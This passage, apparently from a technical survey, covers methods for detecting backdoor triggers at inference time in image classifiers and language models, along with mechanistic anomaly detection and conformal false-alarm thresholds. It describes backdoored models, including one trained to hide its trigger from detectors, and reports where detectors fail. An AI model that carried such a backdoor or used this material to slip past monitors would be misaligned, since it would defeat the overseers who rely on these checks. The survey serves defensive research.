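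A warp or photo filter affects the whole picture and cannot be isolated in one region, so Fu and colleagues added noise invariance mainly for these triggers. A little noise may cancel the warp's effect while leaving the sign readable, which returns the label to the true one. As noise increased, noise invariance fell and then rose again on warped traffic signs, but only fell on clean ones.

### Sixteen settings and six detectors

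The defender does not know where the trigger is or how much noise would disrupt it, so the filter tries 16 region sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and 16 noise variances, from 0.001 to 3. Each measurement is therefore a list of 16 numbers. Some settings do not separate clean images from poisoned ones. For the trigger that raises a digit's label, robustness separated them only at large region sizes. For a trigger made of one pixel in the centre, weakness separated them at small and medium sizes.

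The defender computes all five lists for each of the 30 clean images and fits a separate local outlier factor detector to each kind of list. A sixth detector of the same type combines the five scores into a final one. Flagging an input whenever any of the first five detectors flagged it would also catch most poisoned inputs, but Fu and colleagues could report only that this rule's false-alarm rate was below 30% in most cases. The sixth detector gives a better trade-off between detection and false alarms. Replacing all six with one-class support vector machines made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.928 and 0.973.

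The sixth detector is fitted to the scores that the first five give their own training images, so the filter needs the separate set of 100 clean images to set its threshold.

### The cost of one decision

The same pasted images serve for both robustness and weakness, and the reverse pastes serve for both sensitivity and inverse sensitivity. With 30 clean images, each input therefore needs

3 × 16 × 30 = 1,440

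distinct model calls, besides the original prediction. The labels of the clean images themselves do not add to this, since the defender can store them. Fitting the detectors takes about 28,000 calls, and scoring the 100 images for the threshold takes another 144,000, but the defender does this only once for each model.

Classifying STRIP's ten blended traffic signs took 6 milliseconds, so 1,440 images would take about 0.9 seconds at the same rate. Larger batches could be faster, but a remote service might be slower and charge for every call. A one-second delay may be acceptable for face recognition at a door, but probably not for a car reading road signs.

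A defender could make fewer calls by dropping some measurements, but would miss some triggers. Robustness and weakness together need 480 calls and gave an AUROC above 0.9 for eight of the 15 triggers tested. Adding inverse sensitivity doubles the calls and raises the number of triggers above 0.9 to 12. Detecting the other three, which were warping on CIFAR-10, warping on traffic signs, and an invisible pattern on ImageNet, also required noise invariance. For warped CIFAR-10 images, all four pasting measurements without noise invariance gave an AUROC of 0.508, barely better than chance, and adding noise invariance raised it to 0.924.

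Making more model calls did not clearly improve detection. Fu and colleagues added 16 regions anchored in a corner of the image, which raised the number of calls to 2,400, but AUROC increased for only seven triggers and fell for the other eight.

### Results on 15 triggers

The tests covered handwritten digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10, faces from YouTube videos and 200 classes of ImageNet. The filter's AUROC ranged from 0.924 to 0.992, with a mean of 0.964. STRIP's mean on the same triggers was 0.781. Eight of the triggers show the range of results:

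| Trigger and task | AUROC | STRIP's AUROC | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that raises the label by one, digits | 0.938 | 0.457 | 100% | 7.6% | 0% |
| One central pixel, digits | 0.989 | 0.782 | 92.6% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Photo filter, traffic signs | 0.930 | 0.402 | 90.2% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Two shapes together, CIFAR-10 | 0.965 | 0.967 | 95.5% | 1.9% | 4.3% |
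| Sunglasses, faces | 0.986 | 0.918 | 91.6% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Invisible pattern, ImageNet | 0.984 | 0.875 | 97.6% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| Warping, traffic signs | 0.992 | 0.424 | 97.7% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| Warping, CIFAR-10 | 0.924 | 0.510 | 87.1% | 11.2% | 12.4% |

For ten of the 15 triggers, the filter caught more than 90% of poisoned inputs with a false alarm rate below 5%. It did well even when the trigger was a single central pixel. The photo-filter trigger had largely defeated the first version of the group's 2020 method, but this filter reduced its attack success to zero. The trigger had therefore failed on all of the 9.8% of photo-filtered signs that the filter missed.

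Warping triggers produced both the best and the worst results, so success against a trigger on one task is weak evidence that the filter will stop the same kind of trigger on another. On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced attack success from 99.5% to 12.4%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 93.9% to 85.1%. Even on the digit-recognition model without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

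Fu and colleagues also tried a Mahalanobis detector on the model's hidden features. They gave it all 130 clean images, so that it had as much data as their own filter, but it could not both stop the attacks and preserve accuracy on clean inputs. They attribute this to having few images and many features, perhaps 100 or so. That explanation fits the earlier example with 100 measurements, where a covariance matrix estimated from 110 or 200 examples was unreliable.

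The comparison is informative for a defender with only 130 clean images, but it doesn't show that hidden features are less useful than labels. With more clean data, the same distance worked well on text in Chen and colleagues' DAN, though it failed on traffic signs in the group's 2020 tests.

### Later tests of filters that alter the input

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a label-only filter from the same year, needs much less computation. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at full brightness, and counts how many of the five copies keep the original label. A clean image tends to lose its label as it washes out, while a poisoned one tends to keep the attacker's. The filter can work without any clean images, but if the defender has some from each class, it can also adjust for classes whose images naturally keep their labels. Classifying all the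 copies in one batch made prediction only about 5% slower.

With five copies there are only six possible scores, so a defender who uses the unadjusted score cannot tune the false-alarm rate finely. The cap on brightness also causes errors, as *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out. A clean picture made only of black and white pixels does not change, so it keeps its label and looks poisoned. In a poisoned picture, a white trigger can disappear as everything around it turns white.

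Hou and colleagues re-tested STRIP and SCALE-UP as baselines for their own filter, which Le and colleagues later compared with TED++. Four of the triggers Hou and colleagues used also appear in the original SCALE-UP tests, so the AUROCs from the two studies can be compared. SCALE-UP's original figures below are for the version without clean images.

| Trigger on CIFAR-10 | STRIP, tested by Guo and colleagues | STRIP, tested by Hou and colleagues | SCALE-UP, tested by Guo and colleagues | SCALE-UP, tested by Hou and colleagues |
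|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.971 | 0.962 |
| Patch that varies in place and appearance | 0.971 | 0.884 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.498 | 0.364 | 0.945 | 0.942 |
| Warping | 0.475 | 0.469 | 0.918 | 0.672 |

Both teams found that STRIP works on patches but fails on the other two triggers, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' result for warping. The teams' results for SCALE-UP also agree, except on warping, where they may have built the attack differently. Unfamiliarity with SCALE-UP probably doesn't explain the difference, because Yiming Li is an author of both papers.

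SCALE-UP raised many false alarms even where its AUROC remained high. With its default settings, it flagged 19% to 29% of clean CIFAR-10 images from most classes and 54% to 94% of those from the attacker's target class. A likely reason for the higher rate is that a backdoored model predicts the target label when an image is badly distorted, so clean images that already have that label keep it. Hou and colleagues prove a related result for models whose internal parameters have been amplified.

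*Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) used the SCALE-UP and STRIP scores to find poisoned examples in a training set rather than to filter inputs at deployment. For a simple patch on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.832 for SCALE-UP and 0.9996 for STRIP.

Wang and colleagues found that SCALE-UP scored 0.50 on speech against all seven triggers they tried. SCALE-UP makes recordings louder, which has no effect if the model first adjusts every recording to the same volume. On a speaker-verification model that skips this step, its AUROC was above 0.98. STRIP was nearly perfect when the trigger was an added sound, but scored only 0.762 when it was a room echo. TeCo, from *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), examines how an input's label holds up under different kinds of corruption. It averaged 0.228 on speech, but had scored between 0.675 and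 0.998 in Hou and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests.

Only the team that designed the five-measurement filter appears to have published tests of it. Another team's tests could give quite different results, as they did for SCALE-UP, whose score on warping dropped from 0.918 to 0.672.

The closest independent support comes from STEP, a speech filter by Wang and colleagues that relies on the same idea. Its AUROC averaged 0.979 over the seven triggers and was never below 0.950, using 26 altered copies of each recording instead of 1,440. On a different task with two different kinds of network, it averaged 0.926 and 0.915. These results support the general approach, but they do not cover pasted regions or any of the five measurements on images.

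## Filters for language models and tests against trusted examples

A road-sign filter handles a narrow range of pictures, but a language model may receive a recipe, a legal question or a page of code. Even a large clean validation set leaves out most of what people legitimately write, so an unusual prompt is weak evidence of a trigger. The attacker can also use ordinary text as the trigger, such as a common sentence or a grammatical pattern.

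Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, tested the defence ONION, which deletes words that make a sentence harder to predict, on a backdoored BERT model that classified film reviews. When the trigger was a rare word, ONION cut the attack success rate from 100% to 39%. When the trigger was an ordinary sentence, 94% of attacks still succeeded, and when it was a grammatical pattern, 91% did, no fewer than without ONION. STRIP, adapted to swap words instead of blending images, had an average AUROC of 0.529 across all their tests.

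### Two recent text detectors

The detector in *DUP* reads hidden features, like Chen and colleagues' DAN. It differs from DAN in using the Mahalanobis distance only at the three layers where the clean classes are furthest apart, and in adding a second measurement. For this, it subtracts the features at each layer from those at the next, which gives a list of changes, and computes

s₁ / Σⱼ sⱼ,

where s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of the list, in decreasing order. The ratio is 1 if all the changes lie along one line and lower if they point in many directions. Hu and colleagues expect a trigger to raise it. The final anomaly score gives a weight of 0.9 to the distance and 0.1 to the ratio, after putting both on a common scale.

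Hu and colleagues compute the means, the covariances and the threshold from clean examples alone, setting the threshold to target 5% false alarms. They chose the number of layers and the weight of 0.9, however, after comparing results on poisoned inputs.

Across three datasets, four attacks and four models, the average AUROC was 0.981. The detector missed 6.3% of poisoned texts and flagged 5.9% of clean ones. On film reviews, its highest miss rate was 44%, for the grammatical pattern on BERT.

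DAN did much worse in these tests than in those by Chen and colleagues, who had reported a miss rate of 0.5% with BERT and film-review sentences. With the same combination, Hu and colleagues found that DAN missed 41% of poisoned inputs when the trigger was a rare word and 96% when it was a sentence. Both triggers worked every time in their model, so the higher miss rates are not due to failed attacks being counted as misses. The two teams may have trained the backdoors or set up DAN differently. The gap is a reason to treat any text detector's first results with caution.

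The complete *DUP* system also repairs the model by fine-tuning a copy to give different predictions from the original on the flagged texts. On film reviews, this brought attack success below 6% for all 16 combinations of model and attack, but clean accuracy fell by up to 12 percentage points.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use no clean examples at all. Their filter looks at the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, and asks how much more likely the prompt made each word. If r_t is the word (strictly, the word or part of a word) at position t, and x is the prompt, the filter computes

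s_t = log P(r_t | x, earlier reasoning) − log P(r_t | earlier reasoning).

It then keeps a running total, g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + s_t − 2), starting at the tenth position, and flags the input if the total passes 8.5. One unlikely word is usually not enough to raise an alarm, but several close together can be. For example, successive s_t values of 1, 4, 6 and 5 give totals of 0, 2, 6 and 9, and the last total triggers the alarm.

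On Llama 3 8B, the method's AUROC was at least 0.989 in all 15 combinations of attack and task, while ONION averaged 0.61. The check took less than half a second. Park and colleagues tested only attacks that place the trigger and the malicious instructions in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. They expect the method to work on backdoors trained into the weights too.

The fixed threshold also caused errors. For one attack on mathematics questions, Qwen3 8B gave an AUROC of 0.9997 but only 0.61 on F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. The scores separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A set of clean examples would have helped to place it better.

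### From unusual inputs to unusual processing

If ordinary text can trigger a backdoor, the defender may do better to examine how the model produced its output. Mechanistic anomaly detection means trying to identify when a model has produced an output through something other than its usual internal process. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed the idea to address a broader problem than backdoors.

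ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. The system might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC proposed finding the normal explanation for such predictions in cases without tampering, then testing whether that explanation still applies in a new case. A later summary by ARC describes the aim as checking whether outputs look good "for the right reasons".

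The defender needs only examples on which the model used its normal process and a way to tell whether a new input engages the same process. No one has to understand the process itself. The clean validation set can supply the examples, but the defender then also has to trust that the model processed them normally.

Backdoors make a convenient test because the experimenter knows which inputs should trigger the abnormal process. But the difficulties with P and Q remain. A hard but legitimate question may also make a model work in a way that no trusted example did.

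### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a test in which the abnormal process gives ordinary-looking answers. They fine-tuned language models on questions with two possible answers, training them to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, the faulty rule is to call a sum true only when its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36.

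EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, points out in its *mad research update* that Bob is not always wrong. For example, both characters reject 12 + 14 = 50, so a filter that checked only the answer would not distinguish them. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Mahalanobis detector to Alice's easy questions and reported an AUROC of 0.95 for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's.

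That detector may have been responding only to the name. To address this, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each character 16 names. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples used the 12 other names for each character and came from the hardest quarter. The extra names made detection harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition.

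Johnston and colleagues used Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to test many detectors fitted only to trusted examples. Some detectors used the hidden features directly. Others used attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's output were replaced with its average. They mostly used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor for scoring. On hidden features, the local outlier factor averaged 0.846 for Mistral and 0.762 for Llama, slightly higher than the Mahalanobis distance's 0.816 and 0.741. Checking whether the answer changed when the question was rephrased scored 0.506 for Mistral, no better than chance.

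The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
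| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The "best detector" columns are optimistic, since finding the best one requires Bob's examples.

Some of the failures are weak evidence against the detectors. Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob on the hemisphere, implication and science questions, so there was little to detect. In the science task, more than 99% of the trusted statements were true and more than 99% of the test statements were false, an accidental change that could confuse any detector. The population task had a similar reversal, although the detectors still worked on Mistral.

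The detectors failed most clearly on sentiment. The models did change their behaviour for Bob, and there was no extreme shift in the labels, but the average detector was still close to chance. On modular addition, Mistral barely changed its answers for Bob, yet the average AUROC was 0.878, so the detectors were probably responding to something besides the faulty rule.

Running several of these detectors together may not help much. When the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor both used hidden features, their AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to fail on the same tasks and layers. The correlation was only 0.60 between a detector that used hidden features and one that used attribution, but simply joining the two kinds of measurement gave no improvement.

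### Changing the weights and watching the losses

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's confidence in its original answers. Two photographs of aeroplanes may both depend on the part of the network that recognises wings, so a change that damages this part makes the model less confident about both. A poisoned picture labelled "aeroplane" depends on whatever part recognises the trigger, so the model's confidence in that label should respond to different weight changes.

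The defender splits the clean data into two parts. One part guides the changes to the weights and the other supplies the trusted examples for comparison. Starting from the trained weights w*, each step is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*)] + √ε η_t.

Here L is the loss on a batch of m of the n examples in the first part, and ∇L is its gradient. The gradient term keeps the model working on clean data, the term with γ pulls the weights back towards w*, and η_t is random noise. The constants ε, β and γ set the step size and the strengths of the gradient and γ terms. The updates produce a long series of slightly different models that all still do the normal task.

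At each step, the method computes a loss for every trusted example and every new input,

ℓ_t(x) = −log p(ŷ | x, w_t),

where ŷ is the answer that the original model gave to x. The true answer is not needed. The list of losses for a new input is then compared with the list for each of the N trusted examples z₁ to z_N. With the sign reversed so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

s(x) = −(1/N) Σᵢ corr[ℓ(x), ℓ(zᵢ)].

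Suppose there are five versions of the weights and one trusted example, with these invented losses:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clean input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Poisoned input | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the means gives −0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 for the trusted example, and −0.3, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 for the clean input. The products of the paired values add up to 0.15, and the squares add up to 0.10 and 0.24, so the correlation is 0.15/√(0.10 × 0.24) = 0.97. For the poisoned input, the products add up to 0.02 and its squares to 0.40, so the correlation is 0.02/√(0.10 × 0.40) = 0.10. The anomaly score is therefore higher for the poisoned input, at −0.10, than for the clean input, at −0.97.

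Correlation ignores the size of the losses. Keenan and colleagues noticed that the losses of poisoned inputs tend to jump higher, perhaps because a backdoor is more fragile than the features used for natural images. They therefore also tried the concordance correlation,

2 cov(a, b) / [var(a) + var(b) + (mean(a) − mean(b))²],

which falls when two lists differ in mean or variance. In the example it is 0.56 for the clean input and 0.06 for the poisoned one. For image classifiers, they average the result within each class and keep the highest class average, since a clean picture only has to resemble one class.

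### When the losses should separate

The theory depends on how sharply the loss on trusted examples curves in each direction of weight space. A small change to the weights harms normal performance in a sharp direction but makes little difference in a flat one. A backdoor that relied on sharp directions would tend to damage clean accuracy, so Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors must lie mostly in flat ones. If trusted examples depended only on sharp directions and poisoned inputs only on flat ones, the losses on the two would be uncorrelated.

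In practice the two overlap. Let λᵢ be the curvature in direction i, and let σᵢ = 1/(βλᵢ + γ), which is how much the method lets the weights vary in that direction. Let tᵢ, cᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of the squared gradient that lie along direction i for a trusted example, a clean input and a poisoned input. Define

R = Σᵢ σᵢ√(tᵢcᵢ) / Σᵢ σᵢ√(tᵢqᵢ) and A = Σᵢ σᵢqᵢ / Σᵢ σᵢcᵢ.

R compares how much the clean and poisoned inputs overlap with the trusted example. A is above 1 when poisoned inputs depend more on flat directions. The condition for detection is

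R²A > 1.

This is equivalent to the trusted example having a higher correlation with the clean input than with the poisoned one. It assumes that the gradients never point in opposite ways along any direction, and it uses an approximation that does not strictly hold for real neural networks. It also compares typical inputs, so it does not bound the error rate.

Keenan and colleagues checked the condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute every curvature. The network classified shrunken handwritten digits and had a backdoor that worked 97.6% of the time. Clean gradients had 90% of their squared length in 208 directions, compared with 1,605 for poisoned gradients. R²A was 1.15, so the condition held by a small margin, and the clean correlation should be about 7% higher than the poisoned one. The measured gradients of poisoned inputs were also less aligned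 with those of trusted examples than the theory assumes, which may widen the gap. Nobody has made the same check on a large model.

### Results on images

The main image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, with seven attacks and four datasets in 25 combinations. To compare filters with methods that repair the model, Keenan and colleagues used the defence effectiveness rating:

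DER = [max(0, fall in attack success rate) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2.

A defence that cuts attack success from 100% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that flags every input scores only slightly more, because flagged clean inputs count as errors.

The concordance version averaged 0.93, while STRIP, the best of the earlier methods, averaged 0.83. On warped CIFAR-10 images, which many filters handle poorly, the concordance version scored 0.91 and STRIP scored 0.50. Both filters used thresholds that maximised the score on the test data, which a defender without poisoned inputs could not find.

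Results also depended on the version used. On traffic signs, the plain average correlation scored 0.976 and the class-based correlation 0.898, but on CIFAR-10 the class-based correlation scored higher, 0.963 to 0.930. Against a TinyImageNet attack that slightly coarsens the colours, both scored 0.500, the same as no defence, while the concordance version scored 0.765. The concordance version therefore looks like the safest default.

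When the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training data instead of 5%, the best version averaged 0.63 and the best earlier method averaged 0.59. This may not mean that the filter missed more inputs, because even a perfect defence cannot score above 0.65 if a backdoor works only 30% of the time.

### Results on language models

For language models, Keenan and colleagues compared the plain average correlation with detectors that read hidden features. The simplest backdoor responded to a fixed tag in the prompt. A harder one responded to meaning: each prompt contained a short biography of the user, and the trigger was that the user was a software engineer. Nothing about such a prompt is unusual. The AUROCs at the end of training were:

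| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Average correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

On a model trained to hide its trigger from detectors that use hidden features, the correlation of losses had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for TED and 0.660 for the Mahalanobis distance.

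These figures are impressive, but every triggered prompt produced the same three-word insult, so a filter that searched the model's answers for those words would also have been perfect. The correlation method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it may have detected the strange answer as well as the strange process that produced it.

A test with the quirky models partly addresses this objection, because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated Bob's questions perfectly using a trusted set of Alice's arithmetic questions. But they used the original two names, kept the difficulty the same, and compared all the test questions with one another at once. A filter that must decide on each input immediately cannot make that comparison. Arithmetic was also the easy case for the simpler detectors. A stronger test would use the sentiment task with the larger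 set of names.

### The cost of checking a prompt

Each input needs a fresh loss calculation for every version of the weights. On an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, Keenan and colleagues report these times per input:

| Model | Correlation of losses | Other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 (STRIP), 0.064 (TeCo) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 seconds | about 0.1 (hidden features) |
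| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | not reported |

The image figure is for 2,000 versions of the weights, but 250 would work almost as well and take about 0.015 seconds. The language-model figures are for 1,000 versions and 939 texts processed together. If prompts arrived one at a time, the defender would have to store all the versions or generate them again for each prompt.

*SpecGuard* adds almost no computation because it reuses a check that some services already run to speed up text generation. But it relies on a clean second model, which is a much stronger requirement than clean examples.

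Keenan and colleagues suggest using their method as a second stage. A hidden-feature detector that needs little compute would screen every prompt with a lenient threshold and pass only the suspicious ones to their method, which needs much more. This should work for the fixed tag, which the low-compute detectors already rank well. For the biography trigger, the Mahalanobis distance is barely better than chance, so the first stage would have to pass on nearly every prompt to avoid missing poisoned ones, eliminating most of the compute savings.

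## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

The false-alarm rate depends only on how clean inputs score, so a defender can use clean examples alone to set a threshold that gives roughly the chosen rate. This avoids a misplaced threshold like the one in Park and colleagues' filter. The defender cannot tell from clean scores how many poisoned inputs the threshold will catch.

### Standard deviations and percentiles

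For their 2023 filter, Fu and colleagues take the mean m and standard deviation d of the scores of the 30 clean images that they used to fit the detectors. With the sign converted so that higher means more anomalous, the threshold is

t = m + h·d.

The defender tries different values of h on the separate set of 100 clean images and keeps one that flags an acceptable share of them. If there is no second set, the suggested fallback is any reasonable value of h.

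It is hard to choose a reasonable threshold without knowing how the clean scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, a threshold three standard deviations above the mean (h = 3) gives a false-alarm rate of 0.13%. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the same threshold gives 1.8%, about 14 times as many false alarms.

With the second set, the mean and standard deviation hardly matter. Raising h raises the threshold, and the measured false-alarm rate depends only on how many of the 100 held-out scores lie above it. Choosing h to flag five of the 100 is the same as putting the threshold between the fifth- and sixth-highest scores, which a percentile rule does directly. *TED-LaST*, for example, sets a separate threshold for each class, aiming to flag 5% of normal inputs.

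For the sunglasses trigger, Fu and colleagues report that a larger second set could give a better threshold and cut the attack success rate from 8.45% to 0.9%. Clean accuracy would fall from 97.3% to 95%, so at least part of the improvement comes from accepting more false alarms. A defender with no poisoned images could measure the drop in clean accuracy but not the drop in attack success.

### Conformal p-values

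A conformal p-value turns the percentile rule into one with an exact guarantee. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the standard version. Let s₁ to sₙ be the scores of n held-out clean examples and s the score of a new input. Then

p = (1 + number of sᵢ that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The filter flags the input if p ≤ α, where α is the false-alarm rate the defender will accept. If three of 100 clean examples score at least as high as the new input, p is 4/101, or about 0.04, so a filter with α = 5% flags the input.

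The guarantee requires the clean examples and a new clean input to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of their n + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that no two scores are equal. A new clean input is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest score) to n + 1.
2. If its rank is j, then j − 1 clean examples score higher, so p = j/(n + 1).
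3. The filter flags it when j ≤ α(n + 1). If k is α(n + 1) rounded down, this covers k of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a false alarm is k/(n + 1), which is at most α.

Tied scores can only raise p, so they make alarms rarer and, in the extreme case, prevent them altogether. SCALE-UP has only a handful of possible scores. When *IDEA* tested it on phone-app agents with a 1% target, so many scores tied at the threshold that the detector never raised an alarm.

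With 100 clean examples and α = 5%, k is 5. The filter flags inputs that score above the fifth-highest clean score, and its average false-alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. If the defender used the sixth-highest score instead, exactly 5% of the clean scores would be above the threshold, but the false-alarm rate would average 6/101, or 5.94%. This gap between the two percentages is wider for smaller clean sets. With 30 clean examples, a threshold with one clean score above it appears to give a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, but the average is 2/31, or 6.5%.

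The proof does not depend on the detector or on the shape of the clean data, so, like any guarantee on false alarms alone, it does not ensure that poisoned inputs will be detected.

### Keeping the fitting examples out

The proof fails if the detector is fitted and the threshold set on the same examples. The detector has adapted to those examples but not to the new input, so their scores are no longer exchangeable with the new input's score.

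The error can be large. In the earlier example, a Mahalanobis detector was fitted to 110 examples with 100 measurements each. New clean inputs had an average squared score of 1,375, but a fitted example's squared score cannot exceed 109²/110, or about 108. A threshold set at the highest fitted score would therefore flag almost every new clean input.

*IDEA* is an even more extreme case. Its Mahalanobis check has fewer fitting examples than its 2,048 hidden features, so every fitting example gets exactly the same score and percentiles of those scores can't give a useful threshold. The method therefore fits the detector on one part of the clean data and sets thresholds on other parts. It keeps all screens from the same app in one part so that the held-out examples don't include near-copies of the fitting examples.

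Splitting the clean data leaves fewer examples for fitting the detector and for setting the threshold. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) studies ways to use the same examples for both. In the cross-conformal version, the defender divides the clean examples into, say, ten groups and fits ten detectors, leaving out a different group each time. Every example then gets a score from a detector that was not fitted to it. With 130 clean examples, the defender would have 130 usable scores instead of 100. Hennhöfer and colleagues caution that the guarantees for these methods differ from the exact guarantee for a simple split.

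### What a small clean set can promise

With n held-out examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 30 examples it is 1/31, or 3.2%, so a filter with a 1% false-alarm target would never flag anything. For 100 examples it is 1/101, just below 1%. A 0.1% target needs at least 999 examples.

A second limit is that the guarantee is an average over many possible clean sets, while a defender has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that someone with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms for as long as they use it. If the scores are continuous, the realised false-alarm rate for a given set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with

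mean = k/(n + 1) and variance = k(n + 1 − k) / [(n + 1)²(n + 2)].

For 100 examples and k = 5, the mean is 4.95% and the standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points. Other cases work the same way:

| Target | Held-out clean examples | Threshold | Average false-alarm rate | Standard deviation | Rate exceeded by one clean set in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | Highest score | 3.2% | 3.1 points | 7.4% |
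| 5% | 100 | 5th highest | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 7.8% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 5.9% |
| 1% | 100 | Highest score | 0.99% | 0.98 points | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10th highest | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 1.4% |

With 100 clean examples and a 5% target, the realised false-alarm rate exceeds 5% for about 44% of clean sets and 10% for about 2%. The spread of this rate relative to its mean is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of clean scores that help to set the threshold. Precision therefore depends mainly on k, and low targets need a lot of data because they make k a small fraction of the clean set. When *IDEA* lowered its target to 0.5%, the threshold for its hardest triggers depended on one or two clean scores, and the paper claims reliable detection only at 1%. At the 1% target, its false-alarm rate averaged between 0.6% and 0.8% across repeated splits of the data, but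 the worst split reached 2.3%.

A defender who wants more assurance can raise the threshold. With 100 clean examples, setting it at the second-highest score cuts the chance of a realised false-alarm rate above 5% to about 4% and lowers the average rate to 2%. With 30 examples, even a threshold at the highest score leaves a 21% chance that the rate exceeds 5%. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values themselves so that, with a chosen probability, they are valid for every threshold at once. With 1,000 clean examples and a probability of 90%, one of their adjustments raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The filter then raises fewer alarms, both correct and false.

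These figures are all averages over clean inputs, but false alarms may be concentrated among particular kinds of input. In *SpecGuard*, clean queries with short answers cause most of the false alarms. In *IDEA*, all false alarms come from unusual screens, and about one in seven unusual clean screens triggers one. A user who often produces such inputs will see a false alarm rate far above 1%.

### A guarantee designed for backdoor filters

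Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, apply conformal ideas directly to backdoors. The defender chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a probability δ that the filter may exceed it. If F̂(t) is the share of the n clean validation scores at or below t, the threshold solves

F̂(t) = 1 − α + √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)].

The square-root term accounts for the error in estimating the score distribution from n examples. It comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between an estimated distribution and the true one. With this term included, the threshold set from the defender's own clean data has a false-alarm rate of at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on the average false-alarm rate over possible clean sets.

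The guarantee holds only if α is larger than the square-root term. With δ = 5%, the target α must exceed 4.3% for 1,000 clean examples, 13.6% for 100, and 24.8% for 30. For lower targets, the method sets the threshold at the highest clean score, without the guarantee.

The rule is also very cautious where it does apply. With 1,000 examples and α and δ both at 5%, it leaves only seven clean scores above the threshold, so the realised false-alarm rate will usually be closer to 1% than to 5%. Based on the Beta distribution, setting the threshold at the 39th-highest score would give the same 95% assurance with an average rate of 3.9%. The rule is more cautious because the inequality allows the same error at every point of the distribution, which is more than the upper tail needs because estimates are more precise there. Bates and colleagues criticise the inequality's use in outlier detection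 for this reason.

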